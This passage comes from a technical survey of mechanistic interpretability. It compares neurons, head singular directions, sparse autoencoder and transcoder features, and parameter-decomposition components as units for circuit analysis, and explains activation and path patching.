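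The task also helps explain the small number of neurons. Every prompt depends on the same distinction between singular and plural, so the same neurons can serve them all. However, a circuit that kept more than 80 per cent of the logit difference still needed about 100,000 edges.

Arora and colleagues then traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons, which another language model had described earlier. They picked out by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, turning down a single "say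 a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions are good evidence that the chosen neurons behave as their labels describe. They don't show that the whole circuit is readable, because the 23 neurons are 9 per cent of it and the researchers chose them for being easy to describe. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily and that the field needs a principled way to group them.

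### How many jobs a neuron has

In October 2026, Cammarata made a stronger claim for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the evidence for polysemantic neurons. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped to produce some of that evidence. His claim is a working hypothesis, based partly on preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata treats each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in the model it studied, even by its most generous measure.

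Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to gradual growth during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would find two triggers that seem unrelated. If Cammarata is right, a neuron's history explains its mixture, and researchers have less need to untangle it with a second network.

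*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published the following month, reports measurements to go with the essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero in every forward pass raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.9 per cent. Most weak activations evidently matter little to average performance.

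To count a neuron's jobs, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. The researchers then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Prediction.** Given only the description, a second model judged whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
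- **Simulation.** The researchers replaced strong activations with values predicted from the description. This recovered 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of what could be recovered.
- **Synthesis.** Agents used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is most relevant to circuits because it tests whether a description can replace the neuron while the model runs, though it applies only to strong activations. The prediction test is easier than the figure suggests, since random text is rarely related to a neuron's subject. A description such as "Texas" could pass even if the neuron fires only for Texan cities.

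### Objections to the neuron results

Cammarata acknowledges that the number of functions a neuron appears to have depends on how weak an activation the analyst counts. The strongest activations of a Titanic neuron are nearly all about the ship, while weaker ones also involve other voyages and steam engines. He thinks that including weaker activations usually adds related topics and seldom makes a neuron unintelligible. But an analyst who looks only at the strongest activations will still find fewer functions than one who looks at the whole range.

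Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on whether the analyst judges it by its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to the residual stream, they found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. A circuit study can use the input description for the edges coming into a neuron and the output description for the edges going out.

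A patient analyst who searches for a unifying account after the fact can find something in common between almost any two texts. To guard against this, the analyst can use the account to predict the effect of a new intervention. The "John" description, for example, implies that removing the neuron should lower the score of "John" in both contexts, and probably in others where the name is the right answer.

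Sparsity raises a different problem. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation on 23 open models and asked how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In ordinary models, where every token uses the same MLP blocks, the share fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The number of neurons rose in all four families:

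| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts are compatible with the 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement, because that circuit preserves one logit difference on four kinds of sentence, while the counts are for the whole prediction on an average token. But the counts also show that a few readable circuits are far from explaining everything a model does on even one word.

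inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2 per cent figure leaves out an expert that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues did not prune. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons and not 7.8. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied routes tokens differently, so this may not apply to it.

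Other researchers were less impressed by the essay than its online readers were. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of the best models' inner workings at under 0.01 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

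What a neuron appears to do may also depend on the text used to measure it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that the field set out to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron's main function on ordinary text may not be its function in those situations, and an average loss can hide a rare failure.

Neurons can still be a reasonable first choice. They require no training and introduce no reconstruction error, and analysts can check any claim about a neuron by changing its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons could steer a model about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. An analyst who starts with neurons may therefore find later that a trained unit does a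 particular job better.

### Directions inside a head

Heads have no counterpart to the neuron, because the coordinates inside them are arbitrary. An analyst can still divide the product of a head's value and output matrices, which does not depend on those coordinates. Like any matrix M, it has a singular value decomposition:

M = s1 u1 v1' + s2 u2 v2' + ...

Each term reads the stream along one direction v, multiplies the result by a number s, and writes it along another direction u. The reading directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the writing directions. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 terms. Changing the value coordinates leaves the terms the same, and rotating the whole residual stream rotates their reading and writing directions with it.

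In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used such directions as the units of a circuit. They studied IOI and two other standard tasks, one about pronouns and gender and one about comparing numbers. They found that the name mover heads combine several overlapping functions along different directions, which we would miss if we treated each head as a single node. Some directions remained hard to interpret.

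Singular directions are a good choice when a head clearly matters but seems to do more than one thing. However, singular value decomposition always returns perpendicular directions, even when the head's features are not perpendicular. Suppose a head copies two features that lie along a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), so that M = aa' + bb'. Because a and b are not perpendicular, the decomposition cannot return them. It instead gives a direction along a + b with strength 1.6 and another along a − b with strength 0.4. The two terms sum exactly to M, but neither corresponds to a feature that the head copies.

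The rule also does not always give a unique answer. If two strengths are equal, it allows any pair of perpendicular directions in their plane, as with the identity matrix in the earlier example. The result also changes if the analyst first multiplies the gains from the normalisation step into the head's matrices. With gains of 2 and 1, for example, this changes a head's reading direction from (1, 1) to (2, 1).

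### Training a model to have cleaner parts

The methods so far look for good units in a fixed model. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

This restriction removes much of the freedom that makes a transformer hard to divide. A neuron that reads only the first of two stream coordinates has reading weights (1, 0). If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the weights become about (0.71, 0.71), and one connection turns into two. The rotated model computes the same function but violates the limit on connections. Single coordinates of the stream, queries, keys and values are therefore more plausible units here than they are in GPT-2.

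The researchers then removed as many units as they could while the model still performed a simple task, setting the removed ones to their average activations. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. Each step corresponds to a few nonzero weights that a reader can check.

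At the same loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary ones. That ratio can overstate how much more complicated the ordinary models' mechanisms are, because the units compared included single coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention vectors. In an ordinary model those coordinates are arbitrary, so a simple mechanism that isn't aligned with them will appear to involve many of them. Arora and colleagues found a similar effect when they moved from MLP outputs to neuron activations.

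The sparse models show that a transformer can learn to do such tasks with a mechanism that people can follow, but ordinary models may not learn the same one, since the limit on connections may have led training to a different solution. Sparsity also made the models less capable for their size, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

To study an existing model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, together with maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. They could then change a readable unit in the sparse model and make the corresponding change in the ordinary one. The results are preliminary, and the method loses the main advantage of native units because it relies on a trained translation that may be wrong.

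## Choosing learned parts: features, transcoders and parameter components

An analyst can also obtain units by training. The analyst writes a loss function that measures how bad a given set of units is, and an optimiser searches for the set with the lowest loss. Researchers have done this with a model's activations, the computation inside its MLP blocks, and its weights. The architecture defines heads and neurons, but the loss function determines what counts as a learned unit, so it helps to know which properties the loss favours before interpreting the circuit.

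### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activations at one site, usually the residual stream after a particular layer. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a long list of numbers that are never negative and mostly zero, and a decoder rebuilds x from the list:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ... + f_n d_n

Each d_i is a direction in activation space, and f_i is the strength of feature i on the current token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They minimised this loss, averaged over many tokens:

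loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 ‖d_1‖ + ... + f_n ‖d_n‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to the strength of each active feature. The penalty includes the length of d_i because training could otherwise shrink it by making f_i small and d_i long. The analyst sets λ, and a higher value gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

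The penalty also lowers the strengths of the features that the SAE keeps. Suppose x lies 3 units along the direction of a single feature of length 1. If the SAE gives that feature strength f, the loss is (3 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the strength is 2.5 instead of 3, even though the SAE has the right feature. Many later SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features, so the analyst chooses k instead of λ.

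In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The largest SAE had 34 million features, but about 65 per cent of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million working features.

### Drawing a circuit from features

Whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct still affects the model. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore write each activation as x = x̂ + ε and keep the error ε as a node of its own. The features and the error then add up to exactly the original activation, and inserting them leaves the model's output unchanged. The procedure has four steps:

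1. Run the model on a clean and a corrupted prompt, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and save every feature activation and error.
2. Use integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does for edges, to estimate the effect of patching each node.
3. Keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, and do the same for the edges between them.
4. Test the circuit by setting all other nodes to their average values.

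Marks and colleagues applied this to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small open model. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half of it. The gap is smaller than it looks, partly because a single error node can hold a whole vector of information that no feature describes. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The "neurons" in the comparison also included plain coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and MLP outputs, a baseline that Arora and colleagues later found to be unfair. Li and Subramani used real MLP neurons and found a much smaller difference between features and neurons.

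Making a circuit easier to read can also make it less faithful. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like...". Some of the features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others detect the end of the relative clause, where the model needs that information. Together they give a sensible account of how the model could predict the verb, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

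Features can be useful even when the circuit is incomplete. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. After a person deleted the features that seemed to be about gender, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession on balanced data rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent.

### Dictionary size

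Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members do not divide into smaller units). They tested completeness by "stitching", or moving features between SAEs of different sizes. They mainly used eight SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

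Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one tests whether the smaller SAE lacked that feature's information. If it did, the reconstruction improves; if not, the information is counted twice and the reconstruction gets worse. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one active on the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these tended to improve the smallest SAE's reconstruction, so that SAE was incomplete and not just a coarser version of the larger one.

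Larger SAEs also divide features found in smaller ones into narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a single feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as characters, becomes separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

A larger dictionary can also merge features that were separate. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can describe any coloured shape using six features, with two active at a time, or nine features, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, describing a blue square with both gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature along the diagonal reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature even if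 the network handles colour and shape separately.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and described each original direction with about four of them. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E, among others. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance. Its parts also depend on a chosen dictionary size, so there is no more reason to consider them atomic than the original features. Leask and colleagues accept that their methods do not identify canonical units or the right dictionary size for a task, and they recommend trying several sizes.

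### Random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They matched features one to one between the SAEs in each pair and counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

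Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42 per cent of them. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these features had clear, accurate descriptions, so an accurate description doesn't indicate that another training run would find the same feature.

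The overlap also depends on the training settings. It fell as the dictionary grew or as more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. SAEs that keep only the k strongest features were less consistent than those with a sparsity penalty, so using them to avoid the shrinkage described above may make the features less repeatable.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later found more agreement between runs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The smaller dictionary probably explains some of the difference from the Llama result, and the matching rule, which compared only decoder directions, may also contribute.

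Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable features. The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. This resembles the earlier identity matrix example, where different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Researchers who find a circuit that relies on an unstable feature may therefore have identified the right region of activation space but be wrong to single out that direction within it.

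Even so, SAE features are not arbitrary. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features on a prompt, removed random subsets, and checked how well the sum of the features' separate effects predicted the change in output. They repeated the test after randomly rotating the 16 contributions within their own subspace. The sum was more accurate for the original features in all 18 combinations of model and task. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it left about 2 per cent of the variation unexplained with the original features and 12 per cent with the rotated ones. This helps circuit analysis, because describing a circuit as a list of units with individual effects assumes that the effects roughly add up. Some pairs of features interacted, and including those interactions improved the predictions in every case.

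### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what the stream contains at one place, but not how an MLP block turns one set of features into the next. An edge between features on either side of the block has to pass through thousands of neurons, and its strength changes with the input. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the block. It predicts the block's output from the block's input, again through a small number of active features. Its loss has the same two terms as an SAE's, with the block's output as the target.

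Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With x_l for the stream entering layer l's block and y_l for the block's output, the equations are

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_(1→l) a_1 + D_(2→l) a_2 + ... + D_(l→l) a_l

loss = Σ ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖d_i‖ a_i)

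The matrices E and D hold the features' reading and writing directions. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In the penalty, d_i collects everything that feature i writes. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a strong feature is only slightly larger than for a moderate one, and the total approximates the number of active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest had a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent on the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent on Haiku. Replacing all of a model's MLP blocks with the transcoder gives what they call a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original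 got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so this figure excludes the easiest tokens.

A replacement that is wrong half the time cannot explain an arbitrary prompt. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model and draw a graph from it:

1. Run the original model and save its attention patterns and the numbers by which normalisation divides the stream. These stay fixed from now on.
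2. At every layer and position, add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. As Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes it, this preserves the original MLP outputs.
3. Draw a node for each active feature, input token, reconstruction error and likely output. The edge from one node to another is the first node's activation multiplied by the total weight of the direct paths between them.
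4. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

The result is an attribution graph. Because everything between the features is now linear, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature receives 1.8 from an earlier feature, 0.5 from a token and 0.7 from an error node, its total input is 3.0. The 0.7 cannot be traced further back, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

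In one example, Ameisen and colleagues trace how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features that promote the word's first letter at the right place in the acronym, which in turn lead to "DAG". Pruning typically removed nine tenths of the nodes and reduced the share of behaviour explained by about a fifth.

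The local model always gives the same output as the original on its own prompt because the researchers have added back every error, so this agreement is not evidence for the graph. The share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes is more informative. On one example prompt, this share was 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders with 10 million features and 0.37 for separate transcoders for each layer with the same number of features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, reports that other groups have since drawn such graphs for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

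### Why the replacement's circuit may not be the model's

Transcoders are trained to reproduce the outputs of MLPs, but not necessarily by the same steps. Suppose a model's third MLP block detects "Copenhagen" and writes this to the residual stream, and its fifth block reads it and writes "Denmark". Separate transcoders for each layer would need one active feature in each block. A cross-layer transcoder can reconstruct both outputs equally well with a single feature in layer 3, which incurs a lower sparsity penalty. If we erase "Copenhagen" from the stream between the two blocks, the original model no longer produces "Denmark", but the cross-layer transcoder still does.

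Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the per-layer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other over several layers, while the cross-layer graph collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into layer 1. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it is shorter partly because cross-layer transcoders let features write to later layers.

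Testing whether a graph describes the original model requires intervening on that model. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a feature in the original model and measured the effect on other features, the results had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. One layer after a change, the local replacement model responded much as the original did, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as sources of hypotheses.

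Freezing the attention patterns leaves out another part of the mechanism. If the prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the logit of "Sally". It does not show why the model attended to that word, which is the part that needs explaining. The same problem would arise with IOI, because the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. A graph with fixed attention patterns would omit this middle part of the circuit.

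Transcoder features also split. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They therefore group similar features by hand, which gives the analyst another choice to make.

### From weights to parameter components

Parameter decomposition divides the model's own weights into parts instead of training another network to imitate the model. In the earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, each part is a full set of network weights, and the parts sum to the original weights. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, training keeps only the parts with the highest estimated effect on each batch of examples, which favours parts that matter on few inputs.

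Storing a full copy of the weights for every part is expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) divides each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

W = U_1 V_1' + U_2 V_2' + ... + U_n V_n' + Δ

Each subcomponent reads the stream along one direction V and writes along one direction U, like the term uu' in the identity matrix example. A subcomponent of a 768-by-768 matrix can be stored as 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms in superposition. Subcomponents that tend to be active together can later be grouped into larger components. The method also uses a second network to estimate how much each subcomponent matters on each token, instead of fixing the number of active parts.

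Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build on this with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents fail to cover. They want the parts to have four properties:

| Property | What it requires | How training encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter-faithful | The parts sum to the model's weights | Δ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps Δ small |
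| Minimal | Few parts matter on any one input | A penalty on the importance of each part |
| Mechanistically faithful | The important parts give the right output with any combination of the others | Penalties on the change in output under random and adversarial ablation |
| Simple | Each part does as little as possible | Rank-one parts, and an extra penalty on those used often |

The full loss is a weighted sum of the five penalties:

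loss = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_random + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_Δ

### Adversarial ablation

The second network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each token. Training multiplies the subcomponent by a number m between g and 1, so it stays fully on if g is 1 and may be on, off or anything in between if g is 0. The ablation penalties measure how far the output distribution moves from the original model's. The stochastic method draws m at random, while VPD also searches for the values of m that move the output distribution furthest.

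The requirement covers every combination because removing all the parts judged unimportant at once can hide a mistake. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a test that removes them together. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, and an adversarial search should find this.

The same requirement discourages feature splitting. In the identity matrix example, using all four parts (e1e1', e2e2', uu' and vv') would let us describe every input with just one active part. Their sum is twice the identity, so the remainder Δ is minus the identity. On the input (1, 0), only e1e1' would count as important, and it gives the right output by itself. But the output should stay right whether the other parts are on or off. If uu' and vv' are on while Δ is off, the output is (2, 0), so the four-part description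 fails. The axis division and the diagonal division both pass, so the choice between them still depends on the importance penalty, and therefore on the data.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were used, with an average of 205 needed per token. The model's loss was 2.72 with every subcomponent on, compared with 2.71 for the original. The loss rose to 2.94 with only the subcomponents of nonzero importance on, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training.

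The decomposition falls short of its own ideal when ablations are chosen adversarially. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging ablation, and 40.2 after 320 steps. So the important subcomponents are sufficient under random ablation and a weak adversary, but not under every combination of ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

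They also compared VPD with transcoders on the same model, replacing all four MLP blocks at once. When each method was trained in its usual way, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting them. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's activations. When the objectives matched, VPD lost its general lead, although VPD still performed more consistently on objectives it had not trained on. The comparison on splitting is more favourable to VPD. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count, across an eightfold range in the number available, whereas the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size.

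To draw a circuit, Bushnaq and colleagues optimise the importance values again for one behaviour, such as closing a bracket. They then use gradients to estimate how strongly the remaining subcomponents affect one another.

Their attention results complicate the use of heads as units. Ordinary code stacks the query matrices of a layer's heads into one large matrix, so a subcomponent of that matrix can extend over all of them. Most query and key subcomponents had sizeable weights in every one of the layer's six heads. That alone is weak evidence, but the researchers also traced a specific behaviour. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, and most researchers would label it a previous-token head. A single pair of query and key subcomponents supported attention to recent tokens in that head and in several others. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated this attention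 in every head where it had been substantial, so patching only the labelled head would have caught just part of the mechanism.

### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried to extend parameter decomposition to larger models by tying it to activations. Each of their weight components is on only when a matching feature is active, much like a feature in an SAE. The loss is

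loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ ‖r − r̂‖²

where y is the output of the weight matrix and r is the nearby activation that the features describe, with a fixed average number of features active. This makes a transcoder a special case of parameter decomposition, since a transcoder feature also reads one direction and writes another when it is active.

Cao and colleagues tested the components by giving a language model four texts on which a component was active and one on which it was not, and asking for the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. On one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, their components scored 0.62 and VPD's scored 0.20. On one from Qwen-3-8B, the scores were 0.57 and 0.22. VPD evidently did not carry over to these models in the form they tried. However, the test measures whether a component is active on similar texts. Cao and colleagues also left out VPD's ablation penalties, which had given mixed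 or worse results on their measures. Their components are easier to describe, but their training does not require the model to work whichever inactive components are ablated.

They also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the IOI circuit. In head 8.6, one of Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads, removing one query component and one key component from the weights suppressed most of the head's characteristic attention. This pair received input from components in a duplicate-token head and an induction head, which agrees with the manual circuit. It is encouraging that such different methods agree, though the researchers already knew which heads to examine.

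The table compares the learned units. The last column gives the largest model in the studies described so far.

| Unit | What is exact | What is learned | Settings that shape it | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Features plus the error term equal the activation | Reading and writing directions | Site, dictionary size, λ or k, random seed | Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (sizes undisclosed) |
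| Transcoder feature, one layer | Features plus the error term equal the MLP output | Reading and writing directions | Dictionary size, sparsity | Qwen3-4B |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | The output on one prompt, once errors are added and attention is frozen | A reading direction, and a writing direction for each later layer | Dictionary size, λ, c, pruning threshold | Claude 3.5 Haiku (size undisclosed) |
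| VPD subcomponent | Subcomponents plus Δ equal the weights | Vectors U and V, and the importance network | Number of subcomponents, the five β weights, strength of the adversary | 67 million parameters |
| Weight component tied to a feature | Nothing by construction | Vectors U and V, and the features that switch them on | Number of components, number active per token, which activation the features describe | GPT-2 small in full, one matrix of Qwen-3-8B |

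## Choosing where to intervene

An analyst who has chosen attention heads as the units must still choose whether to change what a head writes, what it reads, or only the part of its output that one later head receives. These interventions can give different results, so any claim about a head's importance depends on where the analyst intervened.

| Site | Question the experiment answers |
|---|---|
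| Residual stream after one layer, at one token position | Do later layers depend on what the stream holds at this point? |
| Output of a head or MLP block | How much does the behaviour depend on what this part writes? |
| A head's query or key input | What determines where this head attends? |
| A head's value input | What determines the information this head copies? |
| One edge or path | How much does one part matter by way of another? |
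| A subspace, often a single direction | Which part of an activation vector carries a given variable? |
| A weight | Which part's learned weights produce a signal? |

In the IOI circuit, patching a name mover head's output replaces the name it copies to the end of the sentence. Patching only its query leaves both names available to copy but can make the head attend to the wrong one. The earlier S-inhibition heads influence the name mover heads mainly through this query, so patching only the name mover heads' outputs will not reveal how that influence works.

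### Total and direct effects

After changing one part of a model, the analyst has to decide whether to let later parts respond. Suppose head A writes a = 1, a later head B computes b = 2a, and the readout is a + b.

| Intervention | a | b | Readout | Drop in readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Set a to 0 and let B respond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Set a to 0 and hold B fixed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
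| Set b to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A's total effect is 3, the drop when B is recomputed. Its direct effect is 1, the drop when B keeps its clean value. The other 2 passes through B. Ordinary activation patching measures total effects because everything downstream is recomputed. Total effects are useful for predicting what will happen if a head is changed in a running model. Drawing a circuit also requires the direct effect, since the total effect alone would not show whether A affects the output directly or only through B.

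Total effects cannot be added together either. The total effects of A and B sum to 5, although the readout started at only 3, because both include the route through B. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found the same pattern in the IOI circuit. They paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine earlier heads that detect the repeated name. In all 36 pairs, patching both heads lowered the logit difference by less than the sum of their separate effects, with shortfalls of up to 0.5.

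### Path patching

For path patching, Wang and colleagues pick a sending head and one or more receivers, such as the query input of a later head, and then do the following:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a replacement prompt, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the replacement prompt, while freezing every other head at its original output. Save the values that the receivers would have taken.
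3. Run the original prompt a last time, set only the receivers to the saved values, and let everything after them respond.

When B is the receiver in the example above, b becomes 0 in step 2 and a stays at 1 in step 3, so the readout drops by 2. To get A's direct effect of 1, the researcher makes the readout the receiver. In a real model, that receiver is the residual stream at the end of the last layer.

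Wang and colleagues freeze the other heads but let the MLP blocks recompute, so the "direct" effect they measure from a head to the logits includes paths through MLP blocks. Freezing those blocks too could give a different direct effect for the same head, so researchers need to list which components they froze when they report one.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. Consider a network with two layers, f0 and f1, that each add their output to the stream. Written out in full, it computes

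output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each occurrence its own copy:

output = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

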